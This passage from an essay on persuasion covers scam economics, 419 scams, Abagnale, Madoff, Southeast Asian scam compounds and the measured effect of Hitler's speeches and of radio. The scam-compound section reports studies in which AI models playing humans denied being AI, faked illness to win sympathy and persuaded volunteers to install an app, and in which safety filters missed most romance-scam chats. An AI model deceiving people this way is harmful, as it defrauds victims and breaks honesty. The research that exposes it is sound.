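In the "Nigerian" or 419 scam (named after a section of Nigeria's criminal code), an email offers the victim a share of a fortune if he will help move it abroad. Once he agrees, unexpected fees keep coming up. *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) reports that 51% of the emails in one online collection mentioned Nigeria and another 34% named some other West African country. Mentioning Nigeria seems foolish, since most people have heard of the scam.

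Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research thinks an implausible story saves an email swindler work. Sending a million emails costs almost nothing, but someone has to answer the replies. People who write back for two weeks and then become suspicious take up his time and send no money. The swindler would rather they laughed at the first email and deleted it.

Let *d* be the proportion of people answered who will eventually pay, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of each person who never pays. The average profit per person is

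*dG* − (1 − *d*)*C*

and this is positive only if *d* is greater than *C* ÷ (*G* + *C*). For example, if 1% will pay, the gain from each one must be more than 99 times the cost of a failure.

Suppose a swindler emails a million people, spends $20 of labour on everyone who replies, and takes $2,000 from each victim. He breaks even if 1% of those who reply pay. A plausible email brings 20,000 replies, 80 of them from people who will pay (0.4%). An absurd one brings only 500 replies, but 40 of them are from people who will pay (8%).

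| Labour cost per reply | Profit from the plausible email | Profit from the absurd email |
|---|---|---|
| $20 | −$240,000 | $70,000 |
| $5 | $60,000 | $77,500 |
| $1 | $140,000 | $79,500 |
| $0 | $160,000 | $80,000 |

When each reply costs the swindler $20, the absurd email turns a large loss into a profit, although it halves the number of victims. Below about $4.10 a reply, he does better with the plausible email, and when replies cost nothing he has no reason to put anyone off. He could always have persuaded the 40 additional victims, but they were safe when finding them cost too much.

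An AI that answers the replies would therefore make fraud more profitable without being any better at persuasion than the human swindler, and could do so even if it were worse. If it cost 10 cents a reply and won over only 40 of the 80 people he could have won, it would still make $78,000 from the plausible email, more than the $70,000 he makes from the absurd one.

Cheap replies would remove other obstacles too. In one of Herley's examples, each attempt costs $20 and one in a thousand succeeds, so a swindler who starts with $10,000 has a 60% chance of running out of money before he finds his first victim. Swindlers also need to study many victims to learn how to recognise new ones, which is expensive when victims are rare. Volunteers called scam-baiters waste swindlers' time by pretending to be interested, but this would do little harm to a program that can talk to everyone at once. Swindling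 would still cost something, because someone has to get the money out of the bank and move it where the police can't recover it.

Herley's model is an argument about incentives. He assumed how rare victims are (perhaps one person in 10,000 or 100,000) and did not test which emails earned more. There are also simpler explanations for the mention of Nigeria. Swindlers may copy emails that have worked before, and a story about stolen government millions needs a country that readers associate with corruption.

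Other persuaders besides these scammers filter people this way. When a stage hypnotist asks a whole hall to clasp their hands, he is using a quick and easy test to decide whom to focus on.

### Keeping the mark

Tricksters often want more than one payment, and they want the victim to stay silent. The 419 scam gets repeated payments partly through sunk cost, the tendency to continue with something because of what one has already spent on it. Suppose a victim has paid $5,000 in fees and the swindler asks for another $1,000. Refusing means accepting that the $5,000 is gone, while paying lets him believe for another week that he is about to be rich. Each new fee also looks small compared with the promised millions, so someone who believed the story could keep paying without making any sunk-cost mistake.

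A mark's own wrongdoing helps keep him quiet. Someone who tried to cheat a betting shop or agreed to launder stolen money would have to admit it to the police when reporting the con. Stajano and Wilson report that several victims of the 419 scam went bankrupt and that some killed themselves because they saw no way out.

The sociologist Erving Goffman thought that shame affected the victims of confidence tricks more deeply than fear of the law did. In *On Cooling the Mark Out* (1952), he argues that a victim, or "mark", joins the scheme partly to prove to himself that he is shrewd about money. By the time he loses and learns that he is an easy target, he has dropped the excuses that used to protect him from such a discovery. The damage to his self-image may hurt him more than the loss of the money.

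If the mark seems likely to complain, one of the gang stays behind to "cool" him. This man has already made friends with him, which gives him a reason to be there. Goffman describes several methods, which also appear in ordinary life when someone loses a job or a fiancé:

- letting the mark rage until he has tired himself out
- stalling, so that he can get used to the loss before he is certain of it
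- helping him to hide what happened, so that he looks foolish only to himself
- offering him another chance or a lesser consolation

Sometimes another supposed victim comforts the mark, according to Patterson Smith's *The Literature of Fraud and Swindling*. The gang may also promise to help him recover his money if he waits in another city, and then in another. Some marks lose even more while trying to get their money back.

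Guards and confiscated passports helped keep people at Jonestown from leaving or talking to outsiders. Shame mostly keeps a confidence trickster's victims from talking, without any expense or effort by the trickster. Victims can still leave, and most have left by the time they feel ashamed. A trickster who wants to keep taking money therefore has to delay the victim's discovery of the fraud, as operators of romance and investment scams do for months.

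### Are victims unusual?

The *Real Hustle*, a BBC television series, copied hundreds of common scams on members of the public, filmed them with hidden cameras and gave the money back afterwards. Stajano and Wilson drew seven principles from these scams. (Wilson was one of the presenters.)

| Principle | What tricksters exploit |
|---|---|
| Distraction | People miss warning signs while they concentrate on what they want |
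| Social compliance | People have learned to obey authority |
| Herd | Suspicion falls when everyone else seems to share the risk |
| Dishonesty | People who have done something wrong avoid the police |
| Kindness | Most people like to help |
| Need and greed | People want things badly, and some are desperate |
| Time | Under pressure, people reason less carefully |

In one of the scams, a woman tried to buy an expensive necklace, and two men posing as policemen pretended to arrest her for using counterfeit money. They took the necklace and the cash, which was genuine, as evidence. The jeweller thanked them for saving her from a fraudster. Like the waiter in Derren Brown's programme who handed over a child, the jeweller had a decent reason to do as she was told.

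The jeweller is also a counterexample to the old claim that nobody can cheat an honest man. Swindlers had a motive to believe that claim. Goffman notes that a con man avoids remorse by telling himself that the mark is a fool who wants to profit illegally but has no talent for it. Maurer's marks may really have been crooked, since the wire only works on people willing to cheat, but other scams target people for their kindness or their respect for the police.

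Stajano and Wilson conclude that people fall for scams because they are human, not because they are gullible, but Herley thinks the 419 scam depends on a tiny minority of gullible people. Both could be right, because the share of susceptible people varies greatly between scams. A fake policeman in a shop may deceive most jewellers, while an email from a Nigerian official deceives hardly anyone. We can't work out from the television series how many people a fake policeman would deceive, since it was not a controlled experiment and viewers weren't told how many people refused.

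### Who loses money, and how often

Even the victims of the 419 scam may not be simple people. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a blog post that disputes Herley's use of the word "gullible", reports research in which the victims were mainly well-educated Westerners such as professors, doctors, lawyers and bankers. This fits Herley's model, which requires only that the people who reply are unusually likely to pay. Professionals have money to lose, and medical expertise gives little protection against fraud. Need matters as well as trust, because someone who faces bankruptcy or cannot afford surgery has a strong reason to hope that an offer is real.

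Americans sent the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, about 2.6 million fraud reports in 2024. Of the people who reported fraud, 38% said they had lost money, up from 27% in 2023. People in their twenties reported losing money more often than people in their seventies, although the older victims typically lost more.

These figures badly understate how many people refuse, because few people report an email they deleted or a call they ended after ten seconds. Many victims are also too ashamed to report their losses, and this may be more common in some age groups than in others. Herley wrote in 2012 that widely quoted estimates of how many people fall for such attacks were little better than speculation. The rise from 27% to 38% could mean that scams became more convincing, swindlers chose better targets, or people became less inclined to report failed attempts.

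Past victims are attractive targets. Herley gives the example of someone who has lost money to the 419 scam and then pays a second swindler who promises to recover it. If one person in 10,000 would pay a swindler, but one past victim in 20 would pay again, a list of past victims would contain 500 times as many good prospects as a random list of the same length. At 5%, it would also be well above the 1% break-even point in the earlier example, so the swindler could profitably answer everyone on it without using an absurd story to filter them.

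Even a mediocre persuader with a good list of likely victims can cause repeat losses. These losses are hard to count, because a victim who told nobody about the first will look like a new victim after the second.

### Frank Abagnale

The most famous living confidence trickster is probably Frank Abagnale, the subject of the film *Catch Me If You Can* (2002). He claimed that before he was 21 he had posed as an airline pilot, a doctor, a lawyer and a university professor, and had cashed $2.5 million in bad cheques while the FBI chased him. If this were true, it would be excellent evidence of skill, because he would have repeatedly fooled experts in different settings.

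Most of Abagnale's story appears to be false. The science writer Alan Logan searched public records for his book *The Greatest Hoax on Earth* (2020) and found that Abagnale was in prison for most of the period the story covers, as Logan explains in WHYY's *Could this famous conman be lying about his story?*. Abagnale entered a New York prison in July 1965, aged 17, and, apart from a short period on parole, stayed there until December 1968. The federal case over his fake Pan Am pay cheques involved ten cheques worth less than $1,500 in total. The Louisiana bar association found no record that he had taken its examination.

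Frank Abagnale's real frauds were smaller than the ones he claimed. In 1969, dressed as a pilot, he followed a flight attendant named Paula Parks around the eastern United States, then went to her parents' house in Baton Rouge. Parks had not trusted him, but her parents took him in, and he stole about $1,200 from them in cheques. A local minister introduced him to university staff, who realised he was a fraud, and the police arrested him on 14 February.

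Journalists had already debunked many of Abagnale's claims in 1978. He replied that the people they interviewed were too embarrassed to admit that he had fooled them. Victims often do keep quiet for that reason, but embarrassment can't explain the prison records. When WHYY, a public broadcaster in Philadelphia, asked him about Logan's book, he said that he hadn't read it and didn't think it was worth a comment.

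He did persuade millions of people that the story was true, and he built a career on it as a speaker and fraud consultant. This is his best claim to exceptional skill, but audiences had little to lose by believing him, and each appearance made the next more credible. A television game show led to the *Tonight Show*, which led to a book, which Steven Spielberg made into a film. Even Stajano and Wilson rely on him. Their evidence that distraction works on highly educated executives is a story from one of his books in which managers tell him that they hired cheap foreign programmers, but nobody in the story is deceived.

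### Bernard Madoff

Bernard Madoff's fraud is well established. He founded a Wall Street firm in 1960, became chairman of the Nasdaq stock exchange, and ran a Ponzi scheme, paying existing investors with money from new ones. When it collapsed in December 2008, the invented balances in his clients' accounts totaled about $65 billion.

Madoff's position on Wall Street made people trust him, and clients recommended him to their friends, so he did not have to persuade each investor himself. Many invested through "feeder funds", which collected their money, passed it on to him and charged large fees. Those fees gave the funds' managers a good reason not to ask awkward questions. Being allowed to invest with Madoff also seemed like a privilege, so people sought him out, and investors who insisted on seeing how he traded could go elsewhere. His scheme filtered its victims much as the absurd email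 does, but it selected people who trusted his reputation. For years he also paid clients who wanted their money back, which served as a convincer on a vast scale.

People who checked a trickster's claims often refused the offer. In 2009 the inspector general of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, published *Investigation of Failure of the SEC To Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*. It describes private firms that looked into Madoff's business, without any legal power to demand documents, and decided that investing would be unwise. Some did not believe such an ordinary strategy could produce his returns. Others could not find anyone who had traded options with him in the huge volumes he claimed.

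Extracts in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* show that the SEC missed Madoff's fraud despite receiving detailed complaints that justified a thorough investigation. The financial analyst Harry Markopolos sent it his evidence in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The inspector general found no sign that the SEC's staff had improper ties to Madoff that influenced their work. The staff had examined his firm more than once and accepted poor answers, and Madoff then told hesitant investors about those examinations to reassure them.

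## Romance and investment scams run from compounds

Abagnale and Madoff became famous as individuals. Some of the costliest frauds of the 2020s have no famous individual behind them, because criminal companies, mostly in Southeast Asia, divide the work of deceiving victims among thousands of workers, who live in guarded compounds, many against their will. If these workers can talk strangers out of their savings, large-scale fraud does not require a gifted deceiver.

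### From a wrong number to a fake trading account

The scheme is usually called "pig butchering", a translation of the Chinese *sha zhu pan*. According to *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (2024), the scammers see the victim as a pig to fatten before slaughter. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) call it "romance baiting" in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* because they think the older name dehumanises the victims.

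Scammers begin by messaging many people, often with a text that seems to have gone to a wrong number or a greeting on a dating app. If someone answers, the scammer chats with them and finds out their age, job, family, daily routine and investing experience. Scammers soon drop people who have little money, rarely reply or stay suspicious. They move the others to an encrypted messaging app, where the dating site can no longer monitor the conversation. The scammer then poses as a friend for weeks or months, writing every day, remembering what the victim said and occasionally mentioning making money from cryptocurrency.

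Eventually the friend offers to show the victim how to invest. The trading platform is fake, and its owners choose the profits it displays. A worker told Gressel and colleagues that a copy of such a site costs a little over $200. The victim pays in a small sum, watches it grow and withdraws some of it as real money. The old big con had the same step, called the "convincer".

Fake profits and offers of loans then lead the victim to deposit more. When the victim tries to withdraw the money, the scammers demand taxes and fees through the platform and then disappear. Other swindlers may afterward offer to recover the losses for a further payment.

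The scammer posing as a friend also has to deal with the victim's doubts. One victim refused to invest for a long time and said the investment looked risky. The scammer praised this caution and apologised for causing discomfort. Later he asked the victim to help manage *his* account, and talked about moving to the same city and building a life together. Compounds train their staff to use these tactics, which a talented con man might well have used too.

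### Who does the work

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of trafficking, and the other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found them through charities, survivor networks and existing contacts, so the sample probably contains too few people who were content with the work.

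They mapped one division of about 300 people in Myanmar in detail. About 87% of its staff made first contact with victims and built their trust. The other 13% managed the operation, ran its technology, laundered the money and handled the final stage, when the victim pays. The paper's abstract gives 87% as the share of scam labour in general, but the count comes from this one division. The basic arrangement does seem common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers from one worker to another.

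New workers need no experience. They get training, a character to play and a playbook with replies to common objections, and some just copy and paste. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties who worked in the beauty industry. Most men would not ask for details of that job, and it made her seem too well off to want their money. Inventing this character took some insight into people, but the workers who played her didn't need any.

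The buildings are evidence of the same routine. Thai troops occupied a compound at O'Smach, on Cambodia's northern border, during fighting in December 2025, and later showed it to journalists. The Straits Times' *What does a scam compound actually look like?* describes 157 low-rise buildings, including a hospital, a pharmacy and a hair salon, where the Thai military believes at least 10,000 people worked. It also describes hundreds of notebooks, some containing opening lines for a chat, and whiteboards explaining how to make a fake Facebook account look real. The Los Angeles Times' *Images show abandoned belongings and mock police stations* (2026) also describes soundproofed booths, scripts in several languages, a replica of a Vietnamese bank branch, and mock police stations with uniforms from at least seven countries, used for scams that threaten people with arrest.

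Much of the labour is forced. Criminals lure workers with fake job adverts, threaten those who miss their quotas, and keep workers in debt by overcharging them for everyday things. One worker received a bill for "breathing seaside air". The United Nations' crime research institute estimates that at least 300,000 people are in the compounds (UNICRI, 2026). Threats and debt also helped high-demand groups keep their members, but the compounds use them to keep the people who do the persuading.

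The compounds are therefore good evidence that ordinary people with instructions and plenty of time can carry out most of a long con. They are weaker evidence that talent makes no difference, because senior specialists take over for the final stage, which insiders said was too important to leave to anyone else. Nobody has published results for individual workers either, so a gifted few may bring in most of the money. But if a frightened recruit can follow a playbook after a few weeks' training, an AI probably can too, so the premise that an AI can acquire the skill is fairly safe for this kind of fraud.

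### Reported losses and estimates

The firmest figures come from complaints to the police. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 61,559 complaints of cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, with losses of $7.2 billion. Complaints rose by 48% from 2024 and losses by 25%. The average loss was about $117,000, and about $202,000 among people aged 60 or over. These figures omit victims who were too ashamed to complain or had not yet noticed the fraud, and they include some cryptocurrency frauds that involved no long friendship.

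United Nations estimates are far larger and cover different victims. In July 2026 the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) estimated that online scams cost people in East and Southeast Asia, Australia and New Zealand up to $114.1 billion in 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Asia-Pacific cyberscam victims lost up to US$114 billion last year* (2026). Most of this was investment fraud. The total was at least triple UNODC's (2024) estimate of $18–37 billion for 2023. Some of that increase may come from better counting, and the total includes scams that don't involve romance.

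For *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, John Griffin, a finance professor at the University of Texas at Austin, and Kevin Mei collected the cryptocurrency addresses of more than 4,000 victims and traced their money through public transaction records. In an early draft, they found that the networks had moved at least $75.3 billion into suspicious accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges between January 2020 and February 2024. Many people, including Gressel and colleagues, have described this sum as stolen money.

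The figure measures flows of money. DSHR's Blog (2024) notes the paper's own caveat that some money is counted twice, since a network may send the same money to one exchange and then to another. Griffin told American Banker that some of it could come from other crimes. A later draft gives $27.8 billion a year for 2021–2023, of which $5.6 billion a year came from Western exchanges. Other results vary more between drafts. One draft counts over 32,000 small payments a year that the scammers made to win victims' trust, and another counts over 98,000. The paper discloses that Griffin owns the firm whose tracing tools the study used.

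The $5.6 billion is probably the best figure to compare with the FBI's $4.6 billion, since both mostly concern Western victims. The FBI's figure is what Americans reported losing to investment fraud of all kinds in 2023. The two figures come from very different methods, so their similar size is somewhat reassuring.

### How many strangers for each victim?

None of these totals gives a success rate. Gressel and colleagues describe in detail how the scammers screen people, but not how many they contact for each one who pays. The same figure is missing for Maurer's swindlers.

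The totals allow a rough estimate of how often the scammers succeed. If 300,000 people took $114.1 billion in a year, each brought in about $380,000. At the FBI's average loss, that is about three victims a year for each person in the compounds. If each of them contacted 50 strangers a day for 300 days, or 15,000 in a year, about one stranger in 5,000 would pay. If the average loss were a tenth as large, each worker would have about 32 victims a year, or one stranger in 460.

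Every input here is doubtful. Some of the 300,000 are guards or cooks, people outside the compounds also run scams, and the figure of 50 contacts a day is invented for the example. But workers could reach these totals by winning over only a tiny share of the people they write to. A fair comparison is the Mormon missionaries who converted about one in 1,000 people on unannounced visits, a success rate that isn't usually attributed to extraordinary powers of persuasion.

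The method works well on the people who stay. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not know they were being cheated. The FBI was looking for victims early enough to save some of their money, so it was bound to find many who still believed. Even so, the figure shows how long victims can trust a friend they have never met. One victim was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. The FBI referred 38 of the victims to a specialist for suicide intervention.

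### How the compounds use AI

Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in late 2024. All 34 insiders they interviewed from then on said ChatGPT was part of their daily work, and 30 mentioned using a VPN (software that hides where a user is) to reach it. Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. Workers used ChatGPT to improve the tone of their drafts, translate messages into languages they didn't speak, and suggest replies to victims' messages. Face-swapping software let them make brief video calls in character.

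Fewer than 35% of the 34 described more ambitious uses, such as one worker holding several AI-drafted conversations at once. None reported an AI that built a victim's trust without a human operator or ran the whole scam. Insiders said the main obstacle was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than access to the models. The earlier calculation that cheap replies would make email fraud more profitable assumed that swindlers pay their staff, but the compounds mostly don't. However, AI prices have been falling, and raids make captive workers more expensive.

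Police figures suggest much less use of AI. Complaints to the FBI that mentioned AI accounted for $632 million of investment losses in 2025, about 7% of the total, and $19 million of losses to romance scams, about 2%. But victims can only report AI they notice, and the FBI thinks many don't realise how much AI may be involved. A victim can hardly tell, for example, that a message went through a translation program. The interviews are probably a better guide to how common AI is in the compounds, although 34 people from one region cannot represent the whole trade.

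Gressel and colleagues found in tests that the AI companies' own protections did little to stop this use. They instructed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to play a human character, then asked them 300 times, in five wordings, whether they were AI. The models never admitted it. The team also ran 250 invented romance-baiting conversations through three automatic filters. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 97.6% of fake tax scams but only 2% of the romance conversations, and all of those romance flags were mistakes triggered by harmless remarks. A threat of arrest looks suspicious in a single message, unlike a kind question about someone's day. Newer versions have since replaced the models tested, so the results may no longer hold.

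### A week with two new friends

The same team tested whether an AI could do the trust-building as well as a person. Of the 36 volunteers they recruited, mostly from one university's community, four took part in a pilot and ten others dropped out, which left 22 people from 12 countries. Each texted two partners on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. They thought the study was about online relationships and did not know that one partner was an AI.

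The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. The AI partner used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation and GPT-4o for tasks such as summarising earlier chats. The researchers added software that broke long replies into short bursts, inserted small typos and delayed answers by a few minutes. It also sent a friendly message after a long silence, unless the volunteer had clearly said goodnight. Human and AI partners played similar characters and had a plan for each day. On the fourth day the AI claimed to be ill, to gain sympathy.

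On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake trading platform. The AI persuaded 46% of the volunteers (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four).

The volunteers also rated how much they trusted each partner. The AI scored higher overall (p = 0.007, meaning that chance alone would produce a gap this large about seven times in a thousand). The gap was clear for emotional trust (p = 0.004) and the feeling of connection (p = 0.020). The AI also scored higher on reliability (p = 0.076) and on a scale of trust in online contacts (p = 0.085), but the evidence for those gaps was weaker. One volunteer called the AI's company "almost addictive".

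The app result is less reliable than the trust scores. Since every volunteer had both partners, the right test compares each person's two decisions. Ten people installed the AI's app and four installed the human's, a difference that passes the usual 5% threshold only if all four also installed the AI's app. The apps were also different. The human recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it had been mentioning since the fifth day as a friend's project it was helping with.

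Volunteers also had a reason to trust both partners that no scam victim has, because the partners introduced themselves as part of the study team. A volunteer who installed the app may have assumed that a university would not send anything harmful, much as Orne and Evans's students assumed that nobody would let the snake bite them. Most volunteers refused the AI despite this reason to trust it.

Gressel and colleagues say that real scammers, with months of practice and desperate reasons to succeed, would probably do better than their recruits. The recruits also messaged volunteers as part of their ordinary jobs, while the AI was available all day and always attentive. Volunteers sent 70–80% of their messages to the AI. It may have won mainly by giving more attention, and a person with nothing else to do might have matched it. That would make the result weaker evidence of persuasive skill,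 but the AI would be just as useful to a criminal, for whom giving victims attention is the main expense.

Some volunteers suspected that the AI was a machine, but its replies convinced them otherwise. One asked directly and believed its claim to be typing between work projects. After the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it, compared with about 11 expected from guessing. The researchers attributed this to hindsight bias, but hindsight alone wouldn't show which partner was the AI, so the volunteers had probably noticed differences and explained them away. People who knew that AI scammers were common might be harder to fool than these volunteers.

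The trial is reasonable evidence that an AI from early 2025 could make people like and trust it over a week at least as well as briefly trained amateurs could. The researchers could not ethically ask anyone for money, and they did not test the first few messages, when most targets of a real scam drop out, because the volunteers had agreed to chat. The trial also doesn't show how an AI would compare with the senior specialists who close the deal, let alone with the best human tricksters.

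### What the raids reveal

Cambodia has been raiding compounds since July 2025. By the end of October 2026 the authorities had acted against 972 sites, deported 23,760 foreigners and charged 5,032 suspects, according to government figures in Xinhua's *972 sites raided, 23,760 foreigners deported in Cambodia's anti-scam operations* (2026). That is about 24 deportations per site, so either most of the sites were small or most of the staff had left by the time the police arrived.

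A government official claims the large compounds are gone, but Cambodia has not published a full list of the places it raided, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026). The Star's *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* (2026) reports that hardly any of the powerful people the United States has linked to the scams have been arrested.

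The trade has survived losing its buildings before. The Thaiger's *New fraud center compound found in Cambodia, 50 km from Poipet* (2026) reports that after raids on two centres, KK Park and Shwe Kokko, investigators found a new compound about 50 kilometres from the Cambodian border town of Poipet. Its workers included Thais, Indians and Indonesians. Businesses like this can replace the people who talk to victims fairly easily, which is further evidence that they don't depend on a few brilliant persuaders.

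They would find it harder to replace the services that support the talkers. CNA's *'Insane scale'* describes compounds beside the Vietnamese border that use long-established smuggling routes and brokers, in areas where criminal networks already laundered money through casinos. Online marketplaces sell other services. OCCRP's *Transnational Cybercrime in Southeast Asia Hits Record High*, reporting on a 2025 UNODC study, describes Huione Guarantee, a Cambodia-based platform where criminals could buy fraud tools and launder the proceeds. Experts estimate that it handled more than $24 billion in transactions over four years.

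If AI took over the conversations, scammers would no longer need the dormitories, guards and captive workers, which are the parts police can most easily find. Gressel and colleagues expect raids to speed up automation for that reason. The scammers would still have to collect and hide the money. Cambodia says it has frozen over $300 million in bank accounts, as well as property worth hundreds of millions. Researchers estimate that the country's scam industry takes $12.5–19 billion a year, so the frozen accounts hold about 2% of one year's income.

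## Demagogues and the measured effect of their speeches

Scam compounds get their results from thousands of ordinary talkers, but people usually cite Hitler as a single speaker so gifted that he won over a whole country. For a demagogue, the hardest of the five questions is what would have happened without his speeches, since millions of people who never heard him were living through the same crisis. Researchers can partly answer it for Hitler because German officials published election results by county and historians know where and when he spoke.

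### The popular picture of Hitler

Scott Alexander, who ranks Hitler above Hubbard, writes that the party had 55 members when Hitler joined, which is roughly right. Hitler joined the German Workers' Party in Munich in September 1919. The party numbered its members from 501 to look bigger, and he was number 555. Alexander also writes that party leaders found it creepy that everyone agreed with Hitler, but the best-known remark from the time is more practical. The chairman, Anton Drexler, reportedly said that Hitler had a big mouth and the party could use him.

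By November 1923 the Nazi Party had about 55,000 members, and Hitler's speeches were its main attraction. These years are the best evidence of his personal skill, because the party had little else to offer and Munich's other small nationalist groups, with much the same message, did worse. But his army propaganda unit had trained him as a speaker, and officers later helped fund the party. Hyperinflation and the French occupation of the Ruhr also brought in recruits in 1923.

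Stories of a single speech converting someone are common. Kurt Lüdecke, later a Nazi fundraiser, compared his first Hitler speech to a religious conversion, though he was already a nationalist in search of a leader. Albert Speer joined soon after hearing Hitler address Berlin students. He published his account after serving twenty years in prison for war crimes, when he had reason to say that a great speaker had overwhelmed him rather than that he had agreed with Hitler. In 1934 the sociologist Theodore Abel collected several hundred Nazis' life stories by offering prizes for them, but nobody ran a similar contest for people who went to one meeting and never returned.

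The claim that 90% of Germans approved of Hitler is harder to check, because a dictatorship has no free opinion polls. In a plebiscite in August 1934, about 90% of valid votes approved his taking over the president's powers, but by then he had banned all other parties. Ian Kershaw, in *The "Hitler Myth"* (1987), used secret reports by the regime and its underground opponents to show that Hitler was very popular by the late 1930s. Kershaw links this popularity to successes such as bloodless victories abroad, as well as to propaganda. In free elections, Hitler's party never won more than about 37% of the vote.

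### What 455 speeches did to the vote

*Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) covers the 455 public speeches that Hitler gave between March 1927, when Bavaria lifted its ban on his speaking, and the election of March 1933. It estimates total attendance at 4.5 million or more. Audiences ranged from 400 people in a gym in Hersbruck to perhaps 100,000 on a Hamburg sports field.

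The Nazi vote grew from 0.8 million in 1928 to 13.7 million in July 1932. Even if nobody had attended more than one speech and every listener had switched to the Nazis, Hitler's audiences could account for only about a third of that growth. The rest must have come from listeners passing on what they heard, the party's other campaigning, or other causes.

Hitler chose where to speak, so we can't simply compare the places he visited with the places he didn't. He favoured populous counties and, once he began to campaign by plane in 1932, places near an airfield. Selb and Munzert used these factors, earlier Nazi results, party membership and Joseph Goebbels's speaking schedule to estimate how likely Hitler was to visit each of about 1,000 counties. They then paired visited counties with unvisited ones that had been about as likely to get a visit. A county counted as visited if its main town lay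 within ten kilometres of a speech. They left counties in the next ten kilometres out of the comparison, because people there might have travelled to hear him.

The study compared the *change* in the Nazi vote between elections in the two counties of each pair. This method, difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any lasting difference between the counties, such as one always being more conservative. It assumes that without the speech the vote would have changed by the same amount in both. The table gives the Nazi vote as a percentage of all eligible voters, not just those who voted.

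| Election | Matched pairs | Change where Hitler did not speak | Change where he spoke | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 1930 | 75 | +12.7 | +13.1 | +0.4 |
| April 1932 (presidential runoff) | 26 | +4.0 | +5.2 | +1.2 |
| July 1932 | 160 | +19.3 | +17.0 | −2.3 |
| November 1932 | 84 | −4.9 | −4.7 | +0.2 |
| March 1933 | 36 | +11.1 | +11.6 | +0.5 |

In 1930 the Nazis gained almost as much where Hitler had not spoken since the last election as where he had. The uncertainty range for the difference runs from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 2.8, so he may have helped somewhat, but even 2.8 points is small beside a rise of nearly 13. In July 1932, when the Nazis made their greatest advance, they did significantly worse where he had spoken. It seems unlikely that he put so many people off, and the matching may have missed something about the places he chose.

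Hitler's appearances showed a clear benefit only in the presidential runoff. President Hindenburg, who was far ahead after the first round, limited the campaign to six days and hardly campaigned himself. Hitler flew around the country and made 21 appearances, up to five in a day. If his visits had raised his vote by 1.2 points everywhere in Germany, he would have gained about half a million votes, but he lost by about six million.

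Selb and Munzert looked for effects they might have missed. They found no systematic difference between one visit and three or more, or between small and large crowds. Counting only speeches in the last few weeks before an election gave inconclusive results. One of these comparisons showed a gain of 7.5 points, but it was based on eight pairs of counties. Data from smaller areas in 1930 showed a gain of about 2.4 points within five kilometres of a speech and none at greater distances. Chance could fairly easily have produced the 2.4-point gain.

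German voters may already have been saturated with propaganda by 1932, so one more speech could add little. Unvisited counties also had Nazi posters and marches, as well as some of the party's thousands of local speakers, many of whom learned model speeches through a correspondence course. But saturation does not explain the runoff well, because Hitler's visits seem to have helped there even though he had already spoken at all but one of the 21 places. The reason seems to be that his opponent was nearly silent, although one election is little evidence for any explanation.

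A more serious limitation is that the method measures only the extra effect of a nearby visit. If Germans voted Nazi because they admired Hitler from posters and conversation, his appeal would have raised the vote in visited and unvisited counties alike, and the effect would cancel out. Selb and Munzert think newspapers did little to spread his message, since most were hostile and the Nazis' own national paper sold few copies. That makes it less likely that news reports of particular speeches had a large effect, but his reputation could have spread without newspapers. Their results are therefore strong evidence against the idea that Hitler's speeches spellbound people near the platform, but weaker evidence about his value as a symbol.

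### German radio before and after 1933

Radio could reach people far from any speaker's platform. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Maja Adena and colleagues estimated the strength of the radio signal in each area from how signals weaken over distance and terrain, then related it to votes. Reception depends partly on chance physical features, such as a hill in the way, that have little to do with local politics.

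Before 1933, German radio was mostly pro-government, and the Nazis had little access to it. Better reception was associated with fewer Nazi votes in those years. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933, and his party took over the radio. By the election on 5 March, better reception was associated with more Nazi votes.

The reversal is good evidence that radio could move German voters, and that which way they moved depended on who controlled it. Hitler's speeches were among the new broadcasts, but he had not become a more talented speaker in five weeks. He had gained control of the radio and could keep his opponents off it. Adena and colleagues also found that Nazi radio was most effective where antisemitism had historically been strong, and that it backfired where antisemitism had been weak. This fits a message that persuaded susceptible listeners better than one nobody could resist.

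### Father Coughlin's broadcasts

The strongest evidence on the effect of an individual broadcaster comes from the United States. Charles Coughlin, a Catholic priest in Michigan, had up to 30 million weekly listeners in the 1930s. He supported Franklin Roosevelt in the 1932 election ("Roosevelt or ruin") and turned against him before the 1936 election.

Wang (2020), in *Media, Pulpit, and Populist Persuasion*, calculated how well each county could receive Coughlin's programme from the location, frequency and power of the stations that carried it. He then compared counties that would have had similar signals over flat ground but whose signals differed because of the terrain. A large increase in signal strength (one standard deviation) lowered Roosevelt's share of the 1936 vote by about 2.4 percentage points. Counties with better reception might always have disliked Roosevelt, so Wang also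 compared how the same counties' votes shifted between 1932 and 1936, as Coughlin had turned against Roosevelt between those elections. The result was consistent.

Few people in a county listened regularly, so the effect per listener was larger. The same increase in signal raised regular listening by 12.1 percentage points. Assuming that 70.7% of voters would have chosen Roosevelt without Coughlin, the share of those listeners who turned against him because of the programme was

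2.4 ÷ (0.121 × 0.707) ≈ 28%

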